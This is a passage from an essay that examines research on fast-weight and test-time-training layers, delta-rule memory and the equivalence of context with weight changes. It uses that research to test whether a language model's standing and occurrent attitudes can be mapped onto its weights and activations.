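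Each of these surprising results is weaker evidence against storage than it first appears. Training prepares the slow weights for a certain number of inner steps, so changing that number later could hurt any model, including one whose memory works. Liu and colleagues explain the drop as a mismatch between training and use. LaCT's inner loss is also an odd measure of recall. It is the negative dot product of the value and the memory's output, so it can fall because the output has grown in magnitude, even if it is no more accurate.

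A model that uses keys as queries can still retrieve what it has stored. If it stores the arrival time under a key for "train" and later reads "train" again, the new key will match the old one and retrieve the time. The test does show that these models have little need for a separate query.

The different clusters would matter less in a purely linear memory, where queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products. Suppose every key has a zero as its third number. Adding 10 to the third number of every query would move the queries far from the keys on a plot, but the memory would return exactly what it did before. LaCT's inner network is nonlinear, so the mismatch could do more damage there. But Liu and colleagues showed the mismatch only for the scene model, which performs well despite it.

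The larger gap is that they report no run with the updates switched off. LaCT's language model also has attention over a window of recent tokens. If attention accounts for most of the model's predictive accuracy, many changes to the fast weights will have little effect on perplexity, whatever the fast weights contain.

### Linear attention is also a memory

Liu and colleagues also have a theorem. It covers any inner network whose last layer is linear and has no bias (no constant added to its output). Such a network can be written as *f*(*x*) = *W*φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) stands for the activations that the earlier layers pass to the last one. One gradient step per token then gives this output for a query:

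$$z_t = \Big(W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} g_i\,\phi_{i-1}(k_i)^\top\Big)\,\phi_t(q_t)$$

Here *g* is the step size times the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output, and the subscript on φ is the number of updates made to the earlier layers. The formula has the same form as the additive memory of linear attention, with *g* as the value and φ turning the original key and query into new ones. Momentum keeps this form, since it only changes how much each *g* contributes.

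Linear attention stores associations, so a layer can be both a form of linear attention and a memory. The short algebraic proof therefore doesn't show that these layers store nothing.

The delta rule also fits the formula. With a squared-error loss, *g* is the step size times the remaining error. If the memory starts empty and the step size is 1, writing 3 and then 5 at the same key gives *g*s of 3 and 2, which add up to the corrected value, 5. The formula looks purely additive because *g* already includes the correction.

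LaCT and ViTTT make no such correction in the last layer, because with their dot-product loss, *g* is the value times the step size, regardless of what the memory already returns. Experiments on these models therefore provide little evidence about whether delta-rule layers correct what they have stored.

"Linear attention" is also a loose description when the inner network has several layers. The inner loop changes the earlier layers too, so the features φ depend on everything the model has read. Liu and colleagues show in an appendix that the output then can't be written as a simple weighted sum over past tokens with fixed features. If the inner loop updates only the last layer, φ stays fixed and the description is much more accurate.

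Updating only the last layer lowered LaCT's perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93 and gave the best or nearly the best results on the image tasks. Liu and colleagues then removed other components in turn, including the inner network's extra layers, the learned step sizes and momentum, and perplexity was still only 15.97. Removing the last component, a step that evens out the strength of each update across directions, reduced the model to standard linear attention and raised perplexity to 16.80. Most of LaCT's extra components therefore seem to add little to its predictions. Titans also meets the conditions of the theorem, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

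### Why gradient ascent can work

*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) explains the ascent result with a symmetry. Suppose a linear memory with a dot-product loss should store the value 3. Gradient descent adds 3 at the key, while gradient ascent adds −3, which is the same value with its sign flipped. If the slow weights that read the memory's output also change sign, the rest of the model receives the same number in both cases.

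The symmetry extends to inner networks with several layers. Hu compares an ascent model with a descent model. In the descent model, the last fast-weight layer starts with the opposite sign, and the slow weights read the inner network's output with the opposite sign. The gradient for the earlier layers is proportional to the last layer's weights, so it also changes sign. This cancels the switch from descent to ascent, so the earlier layers change identically in both models. The last layers remain negatives of each other, and the final outputs agree at every step.

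This requires a last layer without a bias, and the keys, values, queries and step sizes have to be the same in both models. Any further processing of the gradients must also respect the change of sign, as ordinary momentum does. Two models trained separately need not end up as mirror images, so small differences like 16.19 against 16.43 are to be expected. But since a model with a working memory could have a mirror image that uses ascent, good performance under ascent can't show that there is no memory. (Hu also found that the ascent option in ViTTT's code reverses only one of its two sets of fast weights, so that test was a partial reversal.)

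A squared-error loss has no such symmetry. With a step size of 0.5 and an empty memory, writing 3 twice at the same key by descent gives 1.5 and then 2.25, which approaches 3. Ascent gives −1.5 and then −3.75. Each ascent step multiplies the old content by 1.5, whereas a descent step multiplies it by 0.5, and changing a sign elsewhere can't undo this growth.

Hu tested whether this matters by training small classifiers with a plain squared-error inner loop. Each read 12 labelled examples and then assigned a new item to one of eight classes. Averaged over three runs, models trained with descent were right 79.5% of the time and models trained with ascent 70.4%, so a model can evidently learn to use ascent well even in this setup. The experiment used one small configuration, and the gap could be quite different in a large language model.

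### Switching off the updates

Hu then changed the inner loop in trained language models, where Liu and colleagues had only added steps to it, and left all the slow weights unchanged. Hu tested TTT-Linear models with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*, in windows of 2,048 tokens.

| Change to the inner loop | Perplexity, 760M | Perplexity, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
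| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction removed from the error | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Prediction removed, size of write matched | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| All updates frozen | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Direction reversed | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

Freezing the fast weights made perplexity 4.2 to 4.5 times as high. This is strong evidence that the updates matter in these models, where TTT layers replace attention and carry most of the information from earlier tokens. Reversing the direction of the updates ruined performance. This doesn't conflict with Liu and colleagues' result with gradient ascent, because the slow weights in their models had been able to adapt to ascent during training.

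Hu removed the prediction to try to isolate error correction, since the plain delta rule without it would just add the target value. In TTT-Linear, this raised perplexity by about 3%. The rise was still 2.8–2.9% when Hu rescaled each token's gradient to its original size, so smaller writes don't explain it.

TTT-Linear is more complicated than the plain delta rule, however, because it applies layer normalisation before it measures the error. Normalisation fixes the overall size of the prediction, so the inner loop gets no gradient for making the prediction larger or smaller. Before training, the prediction's contribution to the gradient points almost entirely in that direction and therefore nearly vanishes. Training changes how strongly normalisation scales each component, and this lets some of the contribution through. In the two trained TTT-Linear models and a TTT-MLP model, Hu found that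 its size was on average 25–32% of the size of the full gradient. (This isn't a share, since the parts of a gradient can partly cancel.)

The remaining gradient still depends on what the memory holds because of the normalisation, so removing the prediction doesn't leave a purely additive memory, and the 3% may understate the value of correction. The effect may also be small because few sentences in a novel revise an earlier statement. A model could lose most of its ability to handle a changed arrival time with hardly any effect on its average perplexity. Hu found that the penalty tended to grow later in each window, as it would if uncorrected content were building up, but the test didn't track any particular association. The test also used only one book, which may have been in the models' training data.

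### What trained models can look up

Perplexity can show that a state matters, but retrieval tests show more directly what it contains. *GradMem* (2026) reports results for TTT-Linear and LaCT trained on lists of keys and values. With few pairs, both returned the exact value about 96–99% of the time on average. With many more, TTT-Linear fell to 38.6% and LaCT to 62.5%, although the best of three LaCT runs reached 91.6%. These layers can therefore store associations when trained to, but less reliably as the number grows.

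Language models show a similar pattern. In *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet, which uses a delta-rule state in place of attention. The model found a single hidden item every time, even in texts of 16,000 tokens. When the text contained several similar items with different keys, it returned the right one only 23.6% of the time at 4,000 tokens and 3.4% at 16,000. LaCT with 760 million parameters found 95.8% of single items at 16,000 tokens, but its score on the test with several keys fell from 70.2% to 24.2% as the texts grew longer. The single-item results strongly suggest that these models store information they can retrieve, while the results with several keys suggest that they have trouble keeping associations apart.

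Hybrid models are different because attention can look up information in the context. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of memory in Qwen3.5-4B, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Falcon-H1-3B, which uses Mamba. After the model read a context, they kept either attention's keys and values or the recurrent state, discarded the other, and asked the model a question.

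With only the recurrent state, neither model ever retrieved the right value from a dictionary, even a very short one. But Qwen3.5-4B still followed an instruction to answer in a particular language 70% of the time, compared with 1% when it had only attention's memory. With only attention's memory, it could name the language it was supposed to use but still answered in English.

Discarding half of a model's memory creates a situation that never occurred in training, which could itself cause failures. The researchers therefore also combined attention's memory from one context with the recurrent state from another. At least 99% of the time, the answer had the dictionary value from the first context and the language from the second. So if Qwen3.5-4B gives the right arrival time for the train, the time most likely came from attention.

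The recurrent state did hold some information, though. After a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only the recurrent state tended to say that "sleep" had been on the list. They also accepted "sunlight" after reading "sunflower" and "moonlight". The state seems to have preserved the topic and parts of the words, but not which words had occurred. Afendulev and colleagues claim only that the state doesn't drive exact retrieval, and it may contain details that the model doesn't use.

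In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a less absolute division between attention and the recurrent state on longer and more varied questions. Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% correctly with both memories, 20.2% when only attention could carry information from the text to the question, and 5.1% when only the recurrent state could. Losing the recurrent state reduced the number of correct answers by a third. The reduction was larger when the answer didn't appear word for word in the text, or when the model had to combine several pieces of evidence.

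Ordinary fine-tuning raised the full score to 34.6% but left the score with the recurrent state alone at 5.0%. Lee and colleagues then added a training objective that sometimes blocked attention to the earlier text. This made the model use its recurrent state more and improved accuracy by 3.9 points on average over ordinary fine-tuning. The weak retrieval is therefore partly a result of training, which does little to make a model store a fact in its recurrent state when attention can already retrieve it.

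The most direct evidence of a stored association comes from a different kind of hybrid. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) gave models stories in which, for example, a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, and asked where the ball was. They replaced the memory in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with the memory from a story that had Alice in the kitchen and Bob in the garden. This raised the probability of "kitchen" relative to "garden" in four of seven hybrids, by a factor of 2.7 in the model with the largest effect. When they rearranged the facts so that a person's name and the position of the fact indicated different places, the two models they tested favored the place associated with the name.

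These layers had therefore stored places keyed by person, and the models could retrieve them. The effect was usually too small to change the model's first choice, because the answer from attention was already well ahead. The other three hybrids showed no effect, although two of them have the same type of memory. All four positive results come from Mamba-2 layers, which use additive writes. They show that trained recurrent states can store associations, but not that delta-rule states in hybrids do.

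*WriteSAE* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for delta-rule layers. It tested whether a standard pattern learned from many writes could replace a single write to the state. In one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the learned pattern disturbed the model's predictions least, deleting the write disturbed them more, and a random substitute disturbed them most in 89.5% of cases. This ordering held in only 17.7% of cases in a head of the original DeltaNet, which has no decay gate. A single direction that blended all the earlier writes dominated that head's state. Individual writes seem to have more distinct effects when older ones fade.

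### Replacing an old value

Testing for correction requires a text that gives one key two different values. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) uses such a task, where small models see every key twice and must return the later value. An additive memory holds only the sum of both values, but the model can still learn to prefer the later one if its keys also encode position. This preference can then cause mistakes in tasks where the earlier value is still correct.

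A stack of additive layers can learn something like the delta rule. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) reports that a one-layer model did no better than guessing among the values it had seen for a key, while a two-layer model learned to return the latest one. The paper proposes that the first layer looks up the old value and the second writes the difference between the new value and the old one. A model whose layers each use an additive update rule may therefore still be able to correct itself.

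Nor does a delta rule guarantee quick correction, because that depends on the size of the steps. Hu worked out what the plain rule returns after *r* writes of an old value and then *r* writes of a new one at the same key:

$$(1-q)\,(q\,v_{\text{old}} + v_{\text{new}}), \qquad q = (1-\beta)^r$$

With β = 0.01 and one write of each value, *q* is 0.99 and the memory returns the two values in almost equal amounts. The new value has twice the weight of the old one only after 69 writes of each.

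In the trained TTT-Linear models, the quantity corresponding to β in the plain rule had typical values between about 0.001 and 0.04, depending on the layer. Values this small are a reason to doubt that a single mention of "7:15" would overwrite "6:40" in any one layer. They can't be used to calculate how long a revision would take, because the models also use normalisation, update in mini-batches and have 24 layers. Hu's study did not test contradictory facts, so how well these models revise what they have read remains open.

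### Adding gradient steps to ordinary models

The layers discussed so far learned to use their updates during training. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) tested trained models that had not learned to do this, having them take gradient steps on the text they were reading. The steps changed ordinary feed-forward weights in the last quarter of each network but did not change the rule for updating any recurrent state. After every 128 tokens, the model took one step to reduce its next-token loss. Its context was limited to the last 2,000 tokens, and the weights returned to their original values at the start of each document.

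This lowered the loss of three transformers with standard attention (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B) by 5–8% on books of 32,000 tokens. It lowered the loss of two hybrids with Gated DeltaNet layers (Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B) by less than 1%. By comparison, letting the unchanged Qwen3-1.7B see the entire book made almost no difference to its loss.

Saka's explanation is that the delta-rule layers already adapt to the document, so another gradient step has little to add. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 are different releases and may differ in more than their layers. Saka also recomputed each 2,000-token window from scratch, so the hybrids' recurrent states presumably held information from only that window, not the whole book.

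The gains did not extend to retrieval. Saka tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.8-27B on tasks that included finding hidden items, answering questions about several documents and classifying legal texts. On the 4,000-token version of RULER, Qwen3.8-27B scored 87% with the full text and 40% with only the last 2,000 tokens. After gradient steps on the full text, it scored 38% when again given only the last 2,000 tokens. Scores on the other tasks did not recover meaningfully either. The updates apparently adjusted the models to a document's vocabulary and style without storing its facts in a form they could retrieve.

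Much heavier training did store facts, but how well the model could recall them depended heavily on the question format. Saka trained Qwen3.8-27B on 100 facts with 20 passes each. In the usual chat format, the model recalled 30% of the facts from its weights, compared with 80% when the fact was in the prompt. In the plain question-and-answer format used for training, it recalled 78% from its weights, even when the question was reworded, and only 53% from the prompt. In a separate test, writing 30 facts into Qwen3-4B lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 86.5% to 48.5%. Much of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and under more lenient marking the score fell to 72%.

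Saka had more success training conclusions into a model's weights. The task was to judge whether three whole numbers fitted a hidden rule. After training on a sentence stating the rule, Qwen3-8B could recite the sentence perfectly but judged new cases no better than chance. Saka then put the rule in the prompt, recorded the model's judgements, and trained a small adapter to reproduce them without the rule. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Qwen3-8B scored 0.83 with the adapter and 0.84 with the rule in its prompt. The hybrid Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.88 both ways, and both models remained almost as good at following other rules. These results show that weights can hold a usable conclusion. But the adapters came from a separate round of training on labelled examples, so they are not evidence that a model's own token-by-token updates would store one.

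## Describing the same computation as changed weights or as changed activations

Liu and colleagues proved that many test-time-training layers give the same outputs as a form of linear attention. Other proofs show that a change of weights can be rewritten as a set of activations, or the reverse. These results are a problem for Chalmers's proposal that a network's weights encode its standing attitudes and its activations encode its occurrent ones. If both descriptions fit the same computation, there may be no fact about whether a model stored a train's arrival time in its weights or in its activations.

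### Reading the memory without building it

Each DeltaNet write adds to the matrix *S* an outer product of the key and the remaining error, scaled by the write strength. Call this scaled error the corrected value, *u*:

$$u_i = \beta_i\,(v_i - S_{i-1}k_i)$$

If the memory starts empty, *S* is the sum of all the products *u k*ᵀ, so reading it with a query *q* gives

$$S_t q = \sum_{i=1}^{t} u_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$$

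The right-hand side contains no matrix. It is a sum over past tokens, in which each token contributes its corrected value in proportion to the match between its key and the query. The definition of *u* still mentions *S*, but the earlier terms of the sum can replace it:

$$u_i = \beta_i\Big(v_i - \sum_{j<i} u_j\,(k_j \cdot k_i)\Big)$$

A computer can therefore run the delta rule with only a list of keys and corrected values. In the earlier example, with β = 1, the model wrote 3 at the key (1, 0), then 5 at the same key, then 10 at (0.6, 0.8). The corrected values are 3, 2 and 7. The query (1, 0) has dot products of 1, 1 and 0.6 with the three keys. Multiplying each corrected value by its dot product and adding the results gives 3 + 2 + 4.2 = 9.2, the same answer the matrix gave. A decay gate multiplies each term by the total decay since that token, so Gated DeltaNet can use a list too.

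*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the list form in its chunked algorithm for DeltaNet. For a long text, the list takes more arithmetic than the matrix, but a chip can do more of that arithmetic in parallel. The algorithm therefore uses the list within each chunk, typically 64 or 128 tokens, and computes the matrix only at the boundaries between chunks, so it never stores the matrix for most tokens.

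Slow weights have a list form as well. Gradient descent changes a layer's matrix by adding outer products of an error signal, *e*, and the layer's input at the time. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, therefore write the output of a trained layer as

$$W x = W_0 x + \sum_t e_t\,(x_t \cdot x)$$

where *W*₀ is the matrix before training and the sum runs over every input the layer received in training. The mathematics dates from the 1960s. Irie and colleagues applied it to small image classifiers and language models, to see which training examples counted most towards a given output. For a large model the list would be impossibly long, but it would give the same outputs.

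### Context as a change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) go in the opposite direction and describe the effect of context as a change of weights. In a transformer block, an attention layer passes its output to a feed-forward network, which starts by multiplying it by a matrix *W*. Let *a* be attention's output for the current token alone, and *a*_C its output when the token comes with a context. The matrix is the same in both cases. Dherin and colleagues look for a change *M* to the matrix that would make the token alone have the same effect as the token in context:

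$$(W + M)\,a = W a_C$$

Subtracting *Wa* from both sides leaves *Ma* = *W*(*a*_C − *a*), and one solution is

$$M = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

It works because multiplying by *a* produces *a*ᵀ*a*, which cancels the denominator. *M* is an outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. It is also a delta-rule write, with *a* as the key, *Wa*_C as the value and 1/‖*a*‖² as the write strength.

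Suppose *W* is the single row (3, 4), and context changes attention's output from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The feed-forward network receives 3 without context and 11 with it. The formula gives *M* = (8, 0), so the changed row is (11, 4), which returns 11 for (1, 0).

Dherin and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries, and that it doesn't affect the matrix's output for vectors orthogonal to *a*. Real blocks add attention's output directly to their result as well, so an exact match also requires changing a bias (a vector the block adds at the end).

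Many current models have no such bias. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) replaces this requirement with two general conditions. Some weights must be able to compensate for a changed input to the feed-forward network, and others must be able to produce any desired change in its output. Gemma, Llama, mixture-of-experts models and most other common designs meet both. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the original result to every token position and every block.

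Goldwaser and colleagues tested their version on Gemma 3 1B with a prompt asking for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. One copy of the model had the prompt, while the other had changed weights and no context. With 32-bit numbers, the two copies produced the same token at every step. With 16-bit numbers, 87.5% of tokens matched, and a more numerically stable formula raised this to 100%.

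However, the researchers had to compute new weights for every token, because *a* and *a*_C both depend on the token. Suppose that for the next token, context changes attention's output from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The original row, (3, 4), gives 7 with context. Without context, the row changed for the previous token, (11, 4), gives 4, the same as the original row. To give 7 without context, the original row needs a different change, (0, 3).

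Finding each change also requires first running the original model on the full context to record the activations that the changed model should reproduce. The changed weights therefore can't explain how the model arrived at its answer. Dherin and colleagues call the updates "implicit" because the hardware never performs them. Goldwaser and colleagues add that infinitely many other changes would give the same outputs, and that the equivalence doesn't show a transformer runs such a learning algorithm.

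Dherin and colleagues also describe the successive changes produced by a growing context as steps of gradient descent, though they acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes fits that description. Their better evidence comes from a transformer trained on simple regression problems, where the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning on the same examples. This suggests that the implicit changes can resemble learning, at least on such tasks, but the model still doesn't store them.

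Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, tried to replace the token-by-token changes with a single stored one. They computed the changes that many example tokens would need, then fit a single change to them by least squares. The table compares Gemma 3 1B given the instruction in its prompt with the same model given the stored change instead.

| Task | Accuracy with prompt | Accuracy with stored change |
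|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up an invented dictionary of 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

The dictionary result became much worse when the questions were worded differently from the examples. A context can be turned into a lasting change of weights, but that change only approximates the context's effect, sometimes poorly.

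### Recurrent memory and attention as regression

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, derive both recurrent layers and softmax attention from one problem. Regression means fitting a function to data, and here the data are the keys and values from the text so far. The layer looks for a function *m* that returns each value when given its key:

$$m_t = \arg\min_m \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \gamma_i\,\lVert v_i - m(k_i) \rVert^2$$

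The designer chooses how much each pair counts (γ), which functions are allowed, and how to search for the best one. If *m* is a matrix and all pairs count equally, the exact solution is the least-squares memory. Ignoring the overlap between keys turns this into linear attention, and making older pairs count less adds a decay gate. Taking one gradient step per token gives the delta rule, and replacing the matrix with a small network gives a TTT layer.

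For softmax attention, each pair counts according to the similarity, *s*, between its key and the current query, and the function only has to be a constant, *c*, near that query. The derivative of the total error with respect to *c* is the sum of *s*ᵢ(*c* − *v*ᵢ). Setting it to zero gives

$$c = \frac{\sum_i s_i v_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

This is an average of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. If all keys and queries have length 1 and similarity falls off exponentially with squared distance, the result is exactly softmax attention.

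The two kinds of layer still do different amounts of computation for each query. In a recurrent layer, how much each pair counts is the same for every query, so the layer can fit one function and reuse it. In attention, it depends on the query, so the layer has to keep all the pairs and solve a new regression problem each time.

They can also behave quite differently. Wang and colleagues tested several layers with no trained parameters on an artificial 256-step sequence whose pattern changed a quarter of the way through. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the new keys differed from the old ones. A least-squares matrix that weighted all past pairs equally still had a high error at the end.

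### The argument from redescription

These results suggest an argument that the line between weights and activations is only a way of writing the equations:

1. A delta-rule layer gives the same outputs whether a computer stores a matrix or a list of activations. For any one token, a transformer gives the same output whether it has a context or suitably changed weights.
2. Whether an attitude is standing or occurrent can't depend on which of two equivalent sets of equations someone uses.
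3. So it can't depend on whether the equations put the attitude's content in weights or in activations.

The argument is most convincing for a DeltaNet reading a prompt. Suppose the new arrival time and the start of the soup recipe fall in the same chunk. A computer using the chunked algorithm holds the arrival time as a key and a corrected value, both activations. A computer that processes one token at a time has already added it to the matrix. Chalmers's mapping would make the arrival time an occurrent attitude on the first computer and a standing one on the second, which is hard to believe when the model, the text and the outputs are the same apart from rounding.

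The argument is weaker for transformers because the equivalent weights change with every token and nothing in the computer corresponds to them. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) reports a closer match in the other direction. Replacing a learned weight change with a fixed addition to the layer's output gave nearly the same accuracy.

The argument may also apply too broadly. Trained layers can be written in the list form too, so even the stored fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can be written as a sum over activations and error signals from training. Anyone who accepts the argument for fast weights therefore has to accept it for slow weights, which leaves the mapping with no clear cases.

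The argument depends on what "equivalent" means. Irie and colleagues call two systems equivalent if they give the same output for every input, however much their memory and computation differ. But two children can give the same answer to 7 × 8 from different states of mind, if one knows it is 56 and the other works it out by adding. If having the same outputs isn't enough for equivalence, the argument fails wherever the two descriptions correspond to different physical processes. Three differences might matter, and each affects the mapping differently.

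### Reusing a stored change

Each write to the fast weights happens once, and every later query reads the result. If an engineer altered the matrix after the model had read the message about the train, the answers to many later questions could change. Each implicit weight change in a transformer applies to a single token, so it has no such effect. This is a good reason to deny that a transformer changes its weights when it reads a prompt.

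Linear attention shows exactly what is missing. Dherin and colleagues work out their formula for this case, where the context's contribution to attention's output is *Sq*, with *S* the additive memory. The implicit change is then

$$M = \frac{W S\,q\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Here *q* and *a* differ for each token, but the fast-weight matrix *S* changes only through new writes. *S* is therefore the part that later tokens can reuse. Softmax attention has no such fixed matrix to separate out.

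But a transformer does store activations that later tokens reuse, namely the keys and values of earlier tokens. DeltaNet's list of corrected values and the state vector in a conventional recurrent network are also stored activations. Reuse therefore separates what a model stores from what it computes for one token and discards, and what it stores includes some activations. The mapping can still work if it assigns standing attitudes to whatever the model stores, but then it is no longer a mapping onto weights.

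### Discarding the record

The list and the matrix also preserve different information. In a head with 128-dimensional keys and values, the matrix always has 16,384 entries, while the list grows by 256 numbers per token. The list is as large as the matrix after 64 tokens and about eight times as large after a 500-token recipe.

The extra numbers contain information that the matrix has lost. With β = 1, writing 3 and then 5 at the key (1, 0) leaves the state (5, 0), and so does writing 5 once. The list holds the corrected values 3 and 2 in the first case and 5 in the second. In the train example, if both times have the same key and are treated as plain numbers, the list holds "6:40" followed by "35 minutes later", while the matrix holds only "7:15". Irie and colleagues make the same point about training, where the list form of a layer loses nothing and is limited only by how well it can retrieve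 what it stores.

The lost information doesn't affect DeltaNet's outputs, because every future read and write depends only on the matrix. But a system that read the list in another way could report that the message originally gave a different time. So a computer that has kept only the matrix differs from one that has kept the list in what it stores, not just in how we describe it.

This partly supports the idea that fast weights are a distinct kind of store. A person can know when a train arrives without remembering who told them or what they believed before, and the fast-weight matrix can likewise hold information without a record of where it came from. Slow weights are similar, because a trained model doesn't keep its training texts either. However, a conventional recurrent network's state vector also has a fixed size and discards the record of its inputs. If standing attitudes are whatever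 remains after that record is gone, some of them are in activations.

The chunked algorithm complicates this because it keeps the list until the end of each chunk and then discards it. For up to 128 tokens, whether the list still exists depends on how an engineer has scheduled the computation. It would be odd if the start of a standing attitude also depended on that scheduling.

### What the system's information can alter

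The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wanted to separate the fixed capacities of a mind, which he called its functional architecture, from the representations and procedures it uses on particular occasions. By his criterion, a function can belong to the architecture only if it is "cognitively impenetrable", meaning that beliefs, goals, inferences and tacit knowledge can't influence it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* illustrates a closely related property with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has just measured them.

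By this criterion, the slow weights of a language model in use are part of the architecture, because nothing the model reads can change them. The fast weights and activations are outside it. Schlag and colleagues note that in every layer after the first, the input that sets the strength of writes to the fast weights already carries information about the context. What a model has read about the train can therefore affect how strongly it writes the next sentence to those weights.

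Rewriting the equations doesn't change this result. *W* stays the same in the computer, even though it seems to change with every token in the formula of Dherin and colleagues. The criterion is therefore a principled basis for treating fast weights and slow weights as different kinds of thing, even though both are matrices that multiply vectors.

This is a problem for the mapping, though, because Pylyshyn's architecture was supposed to contrast with beliefs. If the slow weights are architecture, a frozen model's link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris looks more like a built-in tendency to give a certain answer than a standing belief. A text saying that the tower has moved to Rome might change the model's answers for a while, but it would leave the link unchanged. The fast weights would then be a better place to look for standing beliefs, since new information can revise those weights.

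I think that conclusion is too quick.

The criterion is whether beliefs can influence a function, so applying it requires some prior idea of which parts of the model carry beliefs. But the mapping was meant to identify those parts. The answer also depends on the period considered. Text alters the slow weights during training, and in Hope, even the networks that compute keys and values change as the model reads. Much less of Hope would therefore count as architecture.

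An input can also change what is stored in ways that its meaning gives no reason for. If the recipe's keys happened to overlap with the train's, storing the recipe could shift the stored arrival time, even though nothing in the recipe was a reason to change it. Pylyshyn's criterion requires influence by information, and the fast weights show both that and interference.

The table applies all three tests to the places where a model can hold information while it is in use.

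| Where the information is | Do later inputs reuse it? | Does it keep a separate record of each token? | Does reading alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow weights | Yes | No | No |
| Fast weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| State vector of a conventional recurrent network | Yes | No | Yes |
| A transformer's stored keys and values | Yes | Yes | Yes, by adding entries |
| Activations used for one token only | No | No | Yes |

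No column separates all the weights from all the activations. The fast weights and the conventional state vector have the same answer in every column, although one is a matrix of weights and the other a vector of activations. Anyone who assigns standing attitudes to the fast weights must therefore either assign them to the state vector too or give a reason other than that the fast weights are weights.

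## Whether the state is occurrent or standing

Fast weights hold information that later tokens reuse and new tokens can revise. Whether that information is occurrent, meaning active now, depends on what "active" means, which philosophers disagree about. It also depends on whether we mean the whole matrix or one association in it, such as the link between the train and 7:15.

### The whole matrix and one association

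When a model with a delta-rule layer generates text, the layer goes through the same cycle for every token. It writes, by looking up what the matrix returns for the new key and adding a correction. It reads, by multiplying the updated matrix by the query. Then the matrix sits unused while the other layers run, or while the user takes an hour to reply. (The cycle is less clear-cut when the model processes a prompt, because the chunked algorithm computes the matrix only once per chunk.)

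A read uses every entry of the matrix, but not every association affects the result. Suppose the matrix is the single row (5, 10), which holds 5 at the key (1, 0) and 10 at the key (0, 1). The query (0, 1) returns 10. The computer does multiply the 5, but it multiplies it by zero, and the output would be the same if the 5 were 500. For any key *k* of length 1, the output splits into two parts:

$$S q = (S k)(k \cdot q) + S\,\big(q - (k \cdot q)\,k\big)$$

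The first part comes from the association at *k*, and the second comes from the rest of the matrix. With the key (1, 0) and the query (0.6, 0.8), the parts are 3 and 8. If the query is orthogonal to the key, the first part is zero.

An association in this sense is whatever the memory currently returns for a key, regardless of which writes produced it. In the earlier example, a write at another key raised the value returned for (1, 0) from 5 to 9.2. The association at (1, 0) is then 9.2, even though 4.2 of it came from the other write.

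In practice, a stored value rarely contributes exactly zero. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09, positive or negative, so a stored value would contribute about 9% of its size to the output for an unrelated query.

### Occurrent states as conscious states

In *Occurrent states*, Bartlett (2017) rejects as inadequate two accounts of the distinction between occurrent and standing states that philosophers commonly take for granted. One equates being occurrent with being conscious. The other treats standing states as dispositions that manifest in occurrent states.

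The conscious account fits the usual examples, such as being in pain. It also fits the philosopher O'Shaughnessy's view, described in Steward's *Occurrent States* (2018), that experience is always in progress. Someone who looks at a motionless scene for several minutes has a new stretch of experience at every moment, whereas their knowledge that 9 and 5 make 14 just continues.

But the account rules out unconscious thinking by definition, when it should leave open whether such thinking happens. Someone who gives up on a crossword clue and suddenly sees the answer an hour later may have kept working on it without noticing.

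On the conscious account, a fast-weight model has occurrent states only if it is conscious, and the arithmetic of writing and reading a matrix doesn't show whether it is. If the model isn't conscious, its memory is always standing and none of its activations are occurrent. Chalmers would then find no occurrent attitudes in the network, even though he defined his generalized attitudes so that they don't require a mind. The account is therefore of little use for his project.

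O'Shaughnessy's own view is stricter, since he denied that a series of changes from one state to another could amount to an experience. A model's matrix goes through such a series as the model reads. If he was right, even a conscious model's experience would have to consist of something other than these changes.

### Dispositions and their manifestations

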